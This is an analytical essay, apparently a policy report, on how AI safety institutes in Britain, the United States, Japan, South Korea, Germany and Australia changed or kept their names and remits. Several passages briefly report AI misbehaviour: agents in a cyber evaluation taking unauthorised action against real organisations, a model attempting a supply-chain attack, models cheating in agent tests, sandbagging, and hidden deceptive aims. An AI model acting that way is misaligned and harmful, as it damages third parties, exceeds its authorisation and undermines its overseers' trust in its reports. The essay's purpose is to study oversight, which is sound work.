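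In 2026 the institute's cyber testing unexpectedly overlapped with its research on loss of control. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on. In September it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These cases fit poorly into the usual distinction between safety and security, because the attack was an accident that no person intended but could have done the same damage as a deliberate cyber-attack.

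### Whether the British mandate narrowed

Several writers have concluded that the renaming cut the UK institute off from the concerns of wider society. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for overseeing AI against standards from political theory. Rost judged the institute "strained" on both legitimacy (whether an institution can justify its decisions to the people they affect) and non-domination (whether those people can challenge the decisions). This was partly because the institute had excluded bias, discrimination and broader harms to society, and because the change from "safety" to "security" had removed civil society's concerns from its scope.

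Rost is right about bias, which is not a main subject of any of the 72 later posts. But it wasn't a main subject of any of the 25 earlier posts either, although a February 2024 post about the institute's methods described its experiment with biased career advice. The institute therefore lost one small line of work and the prospect of more. The claim about broader harms goes too far, because since the renaming the institute has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, how AI affects productivity at work and whether an AI system admits to being AI when asked.

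Rost gives the institute its lowest rating, "failing", for its power to correct the problems it finds. The institute cannot demand access to a model or block a release, and companies can stop cooperating at any time. These limits predate the renaming, so they are a fault in the institute's original design rather than an effect of the new name. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgements and that others might disagree on borderline cases.

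Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". This is good evidence that the institute wanted people to see it differently. The new wording also leaves out how harm is distributed, since a society can be resilient as a whole while AI harms some of its members much more than others.

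Rachovitsa went further and wrote that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". She also thought the British institute's new agenda left little room for research on societal resilience and human influence, but the agenda has a section on each, and the institute later published in both areas. It also kept using the word "safety". It called itself the largest government team working on AI safety and security, and in 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety".

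In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued that the official remits of safety institutes had narrowed while testing by outside evaluators, including the UK institute, had grown. Other critics had run these two trends together. Their main worry was that more tests of behaviour would not show whether a model has a dangerous aim, because a model that hides such an aim during a test can leave the same record as a model without one. They wanted evaluators to examine what happens inside a model, which the UK institute had begun to do. Its agenda included using simple detectors on a model's internal activity to catch deception, and comparing the results with those of methods that use only the model's answers.

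Kyle promised that the work would not change, but the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected. Beaumont had joined only a few months earlier, though, and the achievements he lists are fairly broad. The institute had tested more than 30 models, run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and developed ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. His list also includes exercises with national security officials, whose needs had become more prominent.

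In Britain, therefore, the name changed more than the work, and the institute described some of the same work in new terms. One example is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that by February 2026 had £27 million from the institute and its partners and had chosen its first 60 projects. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute invited proposals on how to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers called these problems control and alignment before the renaming, and they still do. A government that adopted only the British name would have copied the least important part of the change. To copy the changes in the work, it would have to set up a team on AI-enabled crime, stop studying bias and keep funding research on loss of control.

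### The US Center's evaluations of Chinese models

In August 2024, NIST (2024) said the American AI Safety Institute's task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The American institute was also drafting advice for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models, which it published for comment in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

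The most detailed evaluations since June 2025 are of Chinese models. In December 2025 the US Center reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. Testers measured its skill at hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

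They also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points they asked about in Chinese, and 7% in English. Finally, they counted downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many in its first month as DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese model, had in its first.

In May 2026 the US Center published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that shows how the Center compares countries. Its staff used nine sets of questions in five equally weighted fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, they used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose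 ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

On the resulting scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task. The US Center put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of them use questions that are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on them. The US Center said it had chosen its tests before seeing the results, which makes the comparison more credible.

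The evaluation is careful, but most of it does not measure danger. The Commerce Department had named only one of the five fields, hacking, as a demonstrable risk. The testers did not report whether the model would resist human control or help someone make a weapon. They did report that it cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Buyers, companies and trade officials need such information more than people who worry about disasters do. The evaluation fits Lutnick's June 2025 instructions on foreign AI.

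The UK institute also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. It found that open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. The American and British figures are not directly comparable because the American one averages five fields. The US Center also compared Chinese models with American ones, whereas the UK institute compared models that anyone can download with models that a company controls. In July 2026 the two bodies worked together on a preliminary test of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, so their different stated purposes did not prevent them from cooperating on a risk that both cared about.

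### Agreements with developers and national security testing

American developers still faced testing after the name change. In May 2026 the government announced agreements between the US Center (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before and after release and for joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that they built on earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

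The testing role was not new. The American institute had tested unreleased models in 2024, and Lutnick had assigned it the task in June 2025. The agreements brought in more companies and made the testing more prominent. Expansión, a Mexican news outlet that drew on the agency AFP, presented the role as a change of policy by a president who had opposed public intervention in AI. It suggested that the change was prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had held back because it was good at finding security flaws. The political mood may well have shifted.

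The clearest case of continuity is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which dates from the Biden administration. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed six participating departments and agencies. In a note later added to the page, NIST said that the taskforce had continued to expand under the US Center and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The note does not identify the new members or give the number of tests they ran, so it is evidence of wider membership but not necessarily of more work.

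Some of the US Center's smaller projects have little to do with rivalry between countries. NIST lists a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and another with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to evaluate AI during procurement. The US Center's research blog has covered competitions in which people try to break models' defences, and models that cheat in tests of agents. The British institute also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and its red team published the result. Cheating is relevant to alignment because the model is not doing what its testers intended. The Americans could study it without mentioning loss of control because it also makes test scores unreliable.

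### The consortium and its group on bias

In 2026, NIST also renamed a larger body, the AI Safety Consortium, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The consortium was founded in 2024 to collect advice from companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traced the change to the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration had asked the consortium to develop measurement methods that promote AI. Membership had grown from about 200 to about 280, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms.

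The consortium has six task groups, which cover testing and evaluation; risks and impacts; the science of evaluation and measurement; bias and limitations of generative tools; documentation cards; and chemical and biological security. The American government had dropped "safety" from two names but kept a group on bias, a subject that Britain had explicitly excluded while continuing most of its other safety research.

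It is unclear how much this group will address discrimination, because "bias" can mean either that a model disadvantages women or an ethnic minority, or that it has political leanings the government dislikes. Rachovitsa cites an executive order that asks for AI free from "ideological bias", and reports that NIST told scientists working with the US Center to remove "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of members. The group may therefore be studying something quite different from what the UK institute gave up. FedScoop also noted that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since 2024. Without such a record, the six titles are evidence only of the consortium's remit.

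The claim that the mandate narrowed is stronger for the US Center than for the UK institute. The Center's published work since June 2025 includes no programme on loss of control comparable to the British one, and its longest evaluations serve national competition. But it also compares mathematics scores, prices and downloads, so "security" is too narrow a word for its work. The taskforce and the agreements with developers continued after the name change, so for those parts only the label changed. Another government that wanted to follow the American work would have to start ranking rival countries' models, and few have both the staff to do so and companies of their own to compare.

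The US Center has also changed its name again and now appears on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change probably came after 23 July 2026, because the UK institute still used the older initials that day when it announced the joint test of Kimi K3. The Center's tasks resemble those of June 2025 but now concern "SI" instead of "AI". The British and American names no longer share any words. Other governments had only a few months to respond to this second change before the end of 2026, so their silence about it is weak evidence of what they think.

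## What other countries call their institutes

Japan and South Korea had AI safety institutes before February 2025, and both institutes still had "safety" in their names in the second half of 2026. Australia also used "safety" in the name of an institute it founded later. Germany's new institute has both "security" and "safety" in its name. None of the four countries adopted the new British or American name unchanged.

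The table covers the eight members of the Network other than Britain and the United States, plus India and Germany. Its last column shows whether changing "safety" to "security" in English would also change the title in the country's own language. Where an entry reads "not confirmed", the institute may well still use its February 2025 name, but the entry does not count as evidence either way.

| Country or body | Name on 14 February 2025 | Latest dated name | Would a change to "security" show? |
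|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (AI Safety Institute) | Same, July 2026 | Yes |
| South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 (AI Safety Institute) | Same, November 2026 | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute; Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Not confirmed | In English only |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Not confirmed | Yes |
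| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Not confirmed | Yes, in English |
| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | Not confirmed | No |
| European Union | European AI Office | Same, August 2026 | No "safety" in the title to replace |
| Kenya | No institute by late 2024 | Not confirmed | No title to change |
| Australia | No institute yet | AI Safety Institute, after December 2025 | Yes |
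| Germany | No institute yet | AISI Deutschland (Security and Safety Institute), August 2026 | In English only |

After the British change, Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reported that some observers feared a two-tier system, in which some institutes would work only on security while others kept a broader task. The paper also described a shift from safety to security "in some jurisdictions", but the only renaming it described was the British one. Of the national institutes whose 2026 names are confirmed, only the British one has "security" without "safety" in its name.

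Kore and Dhawan note that the European AI Office has "safety" only in the name of one of its parts, the AI Safety Unit. If the European Union ever followed Britain's change of name, it would probably rename that unit, and few people outside Brussels would notice.

### Japan and South Korea

The Japanese institute's name spells out the English words "safety" and "institute" in Japanese script. The institute's deputy head, Kenji Hiramoto, still used that name in February 2026 in a Mynavi News interview, *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). The Japanese also use the initials AISI, which they pronounce as a word, roughly "eishi". Hiramoto called the British institute "AISI" too when he compared the sizes of the two institutes. People abroad can therefore keep referring to the UK institute as before without noticing that one word in its name has changed.

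Japan's government had a good opportunity to rename its institute in July 2026. Jiji Press reported in *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」* that the cabinet had revised its basic plan for AI only about half a year after adopting the first version, because it feared that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would make cyber-attacks more dangerous. The cabinet could easily have put "security" into the institute's title in response, but it kept the name and promised to strengthen the institute fundamentally. The drafters may have copied the existing title without discussing it.

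South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024. Its name contains anjeon (안전), the ordinary Korean word for safety. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), a newspaper report from October 2026, gives the name in full, with "artificial intelligence" written out in Korean. *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026), an interview with the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, from 19 November 2026, uses a shorter form with the letters AI. Kim looked back on the institute's first two years and described his plans, which included a sealed-off test facility for companies to share and earlier access to unreleased models, but not a new name.

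Korean officials also keep using "safety" in the names of new projects. A week before the interview, the science ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers, whose name means roughly "AI safety guardians", to report errors and dangers for the institute to check. The institute also hopes to open an "AI safety portal" for public complaints early in 2027. These new names suggest that officials had reasons for keeping "safety" in the institute's title beyond the trouble of changing it.

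"Safety" has a broad meaning in Korea. Kim's examples of AI risk included agents that delete files or spend money without asking, and candidates who use AI glasses to cheat in the national university entrance exam. Exam cheating would fit badly in an institute with "security" in its title, like Britain's, because it is not usually considered a threat to national security.

### Where a change of wording would not show

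A government can copy the British title only if its language has different words for safety and security, and several languages do not. Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (此安全非彼安全; Zhao, 2026) offers engineers a simple way to tell them apart, taken from earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. One event can involve both, as when hackers disable a train's brakes.

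Zhao wants to keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保) for security. Chinese officials already use anbao for the protection of people and premises, as in the name of a joint arrangement between the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies. But Zhao's proposal is for academic papers, textbooks and engineering documents, and it leaves the titles of laws and standards and the official names of institutions unchanged. So even if every Chinese engineer adopted it, a British-style renaming would still not show in official Chinese.

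French has a similar problem, because *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security". The alternative, *sûreté*, is also ambiguous, since it means protection against deliberate attacks in aviation but the prevention of accidents in nuclear engineering. France created INESIA two weeks before Britain renamed its institute, so it cannot have copied the British change, but translating *sécurité* as "security" makes France look like a follower. The French name is also no evidence that France chose safety over security, since the word did not require INESIA's founders to choose between them.

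Canada has to name its public bodies in both English and French, and the French word "sécurité" can mean either safety or security. If Canada renamed its Safety Institute a Security Institute, the English title would change but the French one could stay the same. Spanish has the same ambiguity. Expansión called the former American AI Safety Institute the "Instituto de Seguridad de la Inteligencia Artificial", which would also be a correct translation of the British body's present name, the AI Security Institute. Any Spanish-speaking government that founds an institute will have to explain in some other way which meaning it intends.

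Japanese and Korean distinguish safety from security. In the Mynavi interview, the interviewer explains anzensei, the Japanese word for safety, by adding "AI safety" in brackets, while Hiramoto uses the loanword sekyuriti for security. To copy the British renaming, the Japanese government would only have to replace one loanword with another in the institute's name, and everybody would notice the change.

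Korean has two words for security. Boan (보안) means protecting computers, data and buildings, and anbo (안보) means national security. Both appear in ZDNet Korea's article *고려대 AI보안연구소 출범..."AI보안 세계1위 기여*, about an AI security institute that Korea University opened in 2026. The institute has boan in its name, and it studies topics such as AI that defends against AI hackers and models that can withstand attacks. Its director, Lee Sang-geun, had advised the president's national security office, which has anbo in its name.

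A Korean minister who wanted to follow Britain would therefore have to decide what Kyle meant. Boan would suggest computer security, which is only part of the British institute's task. It would also put the safety institute in competition with other bodies. KISA, the country's internet agency, has set up a division for the AI security industry with boan in its title, according to ZDNet Korea's *KISA, AI본부·위협예방본부·랜섬웨어팀 신설*. Anbo would be closer to the Munich speech, but it would make the institute sound like part of the defence or intelligence services. Neither word suggests fraud or images of child abuse, which the British government also counted as security.

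The ambiguity affects only the British change. All of these languages have separate words for "standards" and "innovation", so an institute that adopted the American title would be easy to recognise.

### How much two unchanged names can show

An estimate of how likely governments were to follow the renaming should include only institutes that had something to change. That leaves out Britain and the United States, which made the original changes. Australia and Germany had no institute in February 2025, and Kenya had not announced one. The European AI Office did not have "safety" in its title, and a change like Britain's, from "safety" to "security", would not have shown in French. The remaining candidates are Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Canada, which is included because of its English title. Only Japan and South Korea have names that are confirmed for 2026, and neither had changed.

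If every institute had the same chance, p, of dropping "safety" from its title between February 2025 and late 2026, and each decided independently, the chance that none of n institutes did so would be (1 − p)^n. The usual practice is to reject any value of p that would make this outcome less than 5% likely. The upper limit on p is therefore the value for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

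When neither of two institutes has changed its name, the 95% upper limit on the chance of renaming is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. The two unchanged names are therefore weak evidence about how likely renaming was. Even if each institute had a 60% chance of renaming itself, both would have kept their names 16% of the time.

If Canada, Singapore and India were confirmed to have kept their names too, the limit would fall to 45%. If one of the five had changed its name, the limit would rise to about 66%. Counting all eight Network members besides Britain and the United States as unchanged would give a limit of 31%, but this would treat Kenya as having decided to keep a title it did not have, and would include Australia, which had yet to choose one. Getting the limit below 10% would take 29 institutes with no name changes, nearly three times as many as the Network has members.

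The assumption of independence is doubtful too. The institutes' heads discussed renaming the Network itself in the summer of 2025 but dropped the idea because some members objected, according to the head of the Korean institute in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). If Japan and South Korea each kept its institute's title partly because the other did, they are closer to one observation than to two. With one observation, the limit is 95%, which rules out very little.

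Someone who initially thought every value of p equally likely would now put the chance of a renaming at 25% on average. That figure seems more informative than the 78% limit largely because of the starting assumption. Two cases are too few to show whether following in name was rare, but they do show that not every country followed the British and American decisions. The governments in both cases kept using the word "safety" in new plans and projects.

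### Australia's choice

The founders of a new institute have to choose a name because they have no existing one to keep. Australia is the clearest example because it works in English and is close to both Britain and the United States. Its government could have called its institute the AI Security Institute without having to rename anything.

Australia chose the name AI Safety Institute. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* described the body as newly created when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the UK institute. The article used the name that the Network adopted in December 2025, so the two institutes were working together long after Britain had renamed its own. Evidently, neither side thought the names needed to match. They agreed to share what they learn about models, do joint research on new risks and exchange staff.

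Ministers from both countries used the words "safety" and "security" together. Tim Ayres, Australia's industry and science minister, said the countries wanted to make sure AI was "safe and secure", and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, singled out cybersecurity as an area of fast-growing risk. The Australian government chose not to put security in its institute's name, but that does not mean it had little interest in the subject.

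The Australian department drafting the announcement may have used "AI safety institute" without thinking about it, because it was the usual term for such a body by 2025. But Britain had already abandoned that term, and Australia was about to sign an agreement with the renamed British institute. On this evidence, the British title had not become the usual term, even among Britain's close allies.

Australia may also use "safety" for things that Britain now calls security. In 2024 the two countries signed an agreement on online safety and security, which covered illegal content, child safety, age checks, abuse of women through technology and the harms of generative AI. A year later, when Britain explained its institute's new name, it put AI-made images of child abuse under "security". Australian officials could consider work on the same images part of a Safety Institute's job.

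### Germany's double title

Germany took longer to settle on a name, and the British example openly influenced the choice. A 2025 opinion in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's public lobbying register, argued that Britain had shown the way by founding the world's first "AI Security Institute" in 2023, and mentioned only in brackets that it was then called the AI Safety Institute. KIRA, a German centre that studies AI risks, lists a campaign for an "AI Security Institute" in the same register. The entry is dated 26 March 2025, less than six weeks after the British renaming, but its current wording dates from June 2026, so KIRA may have chosen the title later.

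German proposals for an institute have used both "safety" and "security". CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a concept for a "German AI Safety Institute" drawn up by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Oxford and other institutions. In June 2026 the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) called for a German "AI Security Institut" modelled on the British one. Later that month an association of AI companies used "Safety" in KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), although the purpose it gave was to prepare the country for cyber-attacks that use AI, which most English speakers would call a matter of security.

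Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute but did not give it a name. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger called the British institute a model. The German press could use *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* for either country's institute, because *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security". English-language journalists had to choose between the two words. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* uses "Safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence for the same institute.

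On 31 August the interior and digital ministries announced that the new body would be called AISI Deutschland. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the letters stand for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Security and Safety Institute", so the S stands for both "Security" and "Safety". Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, put safety first in the English name, as does the city's business promotion site, Invest in Berlin. Pralle and colleagues also write that the institute takes inspiration from bodies like the British one.

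Of the countries in the table, Germany comes closest to following Britain in name. Its minister cited the British institute, its lobbyists cited the British title, and the name includes "security". But the German institute's founders did not choose that word over "safety". Even if they were copying Britain, they adopted only half of the British change, so Germany does not pass the test for following in name.

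The double title also has a domestic explanation. In its first phase the institute draws on two existing agencies: the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy, for safety. A title with only one of the words would have left out one of the agencies. The two ministries might therefore have chosen "Security and Safety" even if Britain had not renamed its institute, but the division between the agencies does not explain why they wanted the initials AISI.

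"Security" also means something different in Germany. dpa-AFX describes the BSI's part as covering how to protect an AI system and its data from attack and misuse, which is close to Zhao's engineering definition. Kyle meant protecting the country and its citizens from people who use AI to do harm. A model can be secure in one sense but not the other; for example, a well-protected model can still help someone plan a fraud. The two meanings overlap when criminals break into a system to misuse it.

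dpa-AFX uses "safety" in a narrower sense than it had at Bletchley Park. Its examples are unintended faults, such as a self-driving car that recognises an obstacle too late or a medical system that misses a tumour. In June, its example was a film service that suggests a horror film to someone looking for a children's film. None of these faults is specific to the most advanced models, and much ordinary product testing would fit the description. The examples are the news agency's and do not limit the institute's task, but they show how a German newspaper reader is likely to understand the name.

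dpa-AFX admits that the line is hard to draw in practice, and mentions the tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI unexpectedly broke into the systems of real companies. Under the division of August 2026, the BSI would presumably take such a case because it involves a cyber-attack, and the Bundesnetzagentur because nobody intended it.

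## What laws, plans and official remits say

The Japanese government has rewritten its institute's official task twice since February 2025 without changing the institute's name. South Korea's parliament wrote a safety task for its institute into law before the British renaming, and the government has since given much of its new AI security work to other bodies. South Korea's institute has also kept its name, so a comparison of names alone would miss the changes in both countries.

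A government that wants more attention to security can add it to the institute's safety remit, assign it to a separate agency, or replace safety with security as the institute's purpose. Britain came closest to replacement, because Kyle put national security and crime first and moved bias out of the institute's scope. Identifying a replacement elsewhere requires checking what was removed from the founding text as well as what was added, because a plan with many references to cyber-attacks may still include all of the institute's original tasks.

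### Japan's founding remit

When Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry gave it a modest task: to "examine the evaluation methods for AI safety and other related matters" (*Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A Cabinet Office paper from the same month listed three provisional tasks: studying safety standards, working out how to carry out evaluations, and cooperating with foreign bodies such as the British and American institutes.

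Security was a small part of this remit. The first task included a survey of AI and cybersecurity, and one of the institute's five teams was called the security team. But the paper's list of teams gives only one example of that team's work, technology against disinformation, which the British government would not have counted as security a year later.

A conference of ministries coordinates Japanese government policy on AI safety for the institute, and national security officials took part from the beginning. The conference's terms of reference, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), list the National Security Secretariat, the government's cybersecurity centre, the National Police Agency's cyber bureau and the defence ministry among its members. The Cabinet Office issued these terms a year before Kyle announced the UK institute's work with the defence laboratory, so the Japanese defence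 ministry's membership is not a sign of British influence. By April 2025 the ministries for health, agriculture and transport, which are not security bodies, had also joined.

The founders put the institute inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and left most questions about the conference for its members to settle by agreement. They did this without a statute.

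### The AI law and the first Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025. Akiko Murakami, the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, summarised it for companies and researchers in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (村上, 2026). The law aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It treats AI as important for national security, the economy and society, and calls on Japan to keep its research capacity and become more competitive. It also provides for a strategic headquarters, a basic plan, guidelines, and investigations of cases in which AI infringes people's rights. In her summary, Murakami does not list the institute among the bodies the law sets up.

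Japan's parliament voted for the law before Lutnick made his statement, and the government promulgated it on 4 June 2025, the day after the statement. Both texts emphasize competitiveness, but because the vote came first, the Japanese drafters must have had their own reasons rather than copying the United States.

The law left the institute's task to ministers, who set it in the Basic Plan. The strategic headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, approved the draft plan unchanged on 19 December 2025. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the official minutes. The cabinet adopted the plan four days later.

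The first Basic Plan calls for a system, with the institute at its core, that goes beyond the safety of AI models to evaluate their wider "appropriateness" (*tekiseisei*, 適正性) and take measures on security. The plan uses "appropriateness" as an umbrella term for transparency, fairness and safety, among other things. It therefore widens the remit to cover more of both security and fairness, whereas Britain had moved its institute only towards security and told it not to work on fairness.

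The governing Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal on the same day that gave the institute almost the same combination of tasks. The party wanted foreign and Japanese developers to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release, and it wanted the institute to become able to assess both cyber-attacks by AI and AI defences against them. It also wanted the government to use the UK institute as its benchmark. The Basic Plan adopted that benchmark for the Japanese institute's size and called the British body by its new English name, so the drafters knew of the change.

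Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also used both words that day. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) reproduces an instruction in which she cited growing anxiety about the safety of AI and told two ministers to do everything possible to ensure AI *security*, using the English loanword. She evidently saw better security as part of the answer to a safety problem, whereas Kyle's press release had presented security as a new focus.

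### The revision of July 2026

The cabinet approved its second plan on 14 July 2026, amid alarm over Claude Mythos. According to The Nation, a Thai newspaper, the plan calls for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers to expand the institute's capabilities.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), in its official English translation, gives the institute four main tasks. It is to write guidelines for safety and security, including for AI agents, and to evaluate frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". It is also to collect and share reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world, and to help write international rules and standards. In a separate list of measures on cyber defence, the government told it to evaluate how good AI models are at cybersecurity tasks.

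The table compares the institute's tasks in the three texts. The last row includes work that the government gave to other bodies.

| Subject | February 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of models | Study standards and methods of evaluation | Evaluate models technically | Evaluate models, guardrails and the traceability of AI |
| Cybersecurity | Survey AI and cybersecurity | Build up measures on security | Evaluate models' cyber skills; collect reports of vulnerabilities and incidents |
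| National security | Security bodies join the liaison conference; no separate task | No separate task | Evaluate frontier models to deter threats |
| Harm to individuals and society | Survey technology against disinformation | Evaluate wider "appropriateness", which includes fairness | No separate task; the communications ministry leads on disinformation |
| Crime | No task | Police lead | Police lead |

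Successive versions of the Japanese institute's remit kept its work on evaluating safety and added security tasks. The largest addition was on national security, because the institute previously had no explicit order to test models for that purpose.

Japan did not adopt the two most distinctive parts of the British remit, a unit for AI-enabled crime and an instruction to stay away from bias. Its institute received no crime unit because the National Police Agency leads on cyber-attacks, fraud and terrorism. In April 2026, 14 months after Britain excluded bias, the Cabinet Office proposed that the institute give technical help with investigations under the AI law. The proposal's examples of harm were deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property, and discrimination in education and hiring that results from misinformation or bias. The proposal was only a draft, and the July plan has no equivalent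 sentence.

In the same draft, the Cabinet Office judged that the institute had not been able to build evaluation tools or run evaluations by itself. The institute had mainly written guides for companies and used the results of other research bodies. It had not examined whether models contained backdoors, malfunctioned on purpose or tried to steer people's opinions. Because it had done little safety or security testing, the government could hardly replace one with the other, and the apparent move towards security was partly a matter of belatedly giving the institute the ability to test models at all.

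In a presentation dated 1 July 2026, two weeks before the cabinet's decision, the institute's staff still described its role in older terms. They listed three roles: supporting the government with research and standards on AI safety, serving as the country's hub for AI safety, and leading international cooperation. They defined its scope broadly, from effects on society to the data that AI systems use, and did not mention security in any of the three roles. This is only weak evidence that the staff resisted the change, because the presentation's list of ministries dates from April 2025 and much of the text may also be old.

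Loss of control is less prominent in Japan's plans than in the British research agenda. The July plan mentions large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and AI agents that carry out cyber-attacks by themselves. But the institute's tasks do not include research on models that work against their users. In April the Cabinet Office drew up a timetable in which human-level general-purpose AI comes into use by fiscal year 2028. It scheduled tests on chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright for the same years. Japan's institute may end up with a wider remit than the UK institute's in some respects and still do less about loss of control, the danger that most worries the British alignment team.

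### Standards and competitiveness in Japan

Japan is also the best place to look for American influence. In its April draft, the Cabinet Office proposed that the institute's purpose should be to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It derived three missions from this: to help trustworthy products spread, to use international standards to speed up innovation and make Japanese industry more competitive, and to deter events that threaten the nation's safety. The second mission is consistent with Lutnick's views.

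A Cabinet Office programme funds the institute's tools for a similar reason. Its stated goal is to increase private investment in AI, and it pays for guides, tests and a possible certification scheme covering both safety and security. One group of the planned tests deals with bias, disinformation and leaks of information, so a programme with an economic purpose can still pay for the kind of safety research that Britain dropped.

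Japanese officials knew about the American change. One page of the April draft has a heading to the effect that the main countries' institutes now emphasise "security" and "standards", and describes how the US Center evaluates adversaries' systems and guards against backdoors. A few pages later, the officials complain that their own institute does not look for backdoors or for attempts to influence opinion. This complaint closely resembles Lutnick's instructions and is the strongest sign of borrowing in any of the Japanese texts. It is not conclusive, because a country that relies heavily on foreign models has its own reasons to check them.

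Japan's interest in standards and competitiveness predates the American example. Its institute had a standards team in 2024, and the government's innovation strategy of that year paired competitiveness in AI with safety. Japan also gives a different reason for the pairing. The first Basic Plan argued that public anxiety about AI was holding back its use, and that safe and fair systems would remove that anxiety. Elizabeth Kelly had made the same argument for the American institute before Lutnick treated safety standards as an obstacle.

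Japan did not join the American campaign against other countries' rules. In the July plan, the government promised to lead international discussions on governing the most capable models and to review its own AI law continuously. It also wanted to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company. The plan did not name the United States, but a Japanese official reading that sentence would think of American companies first.

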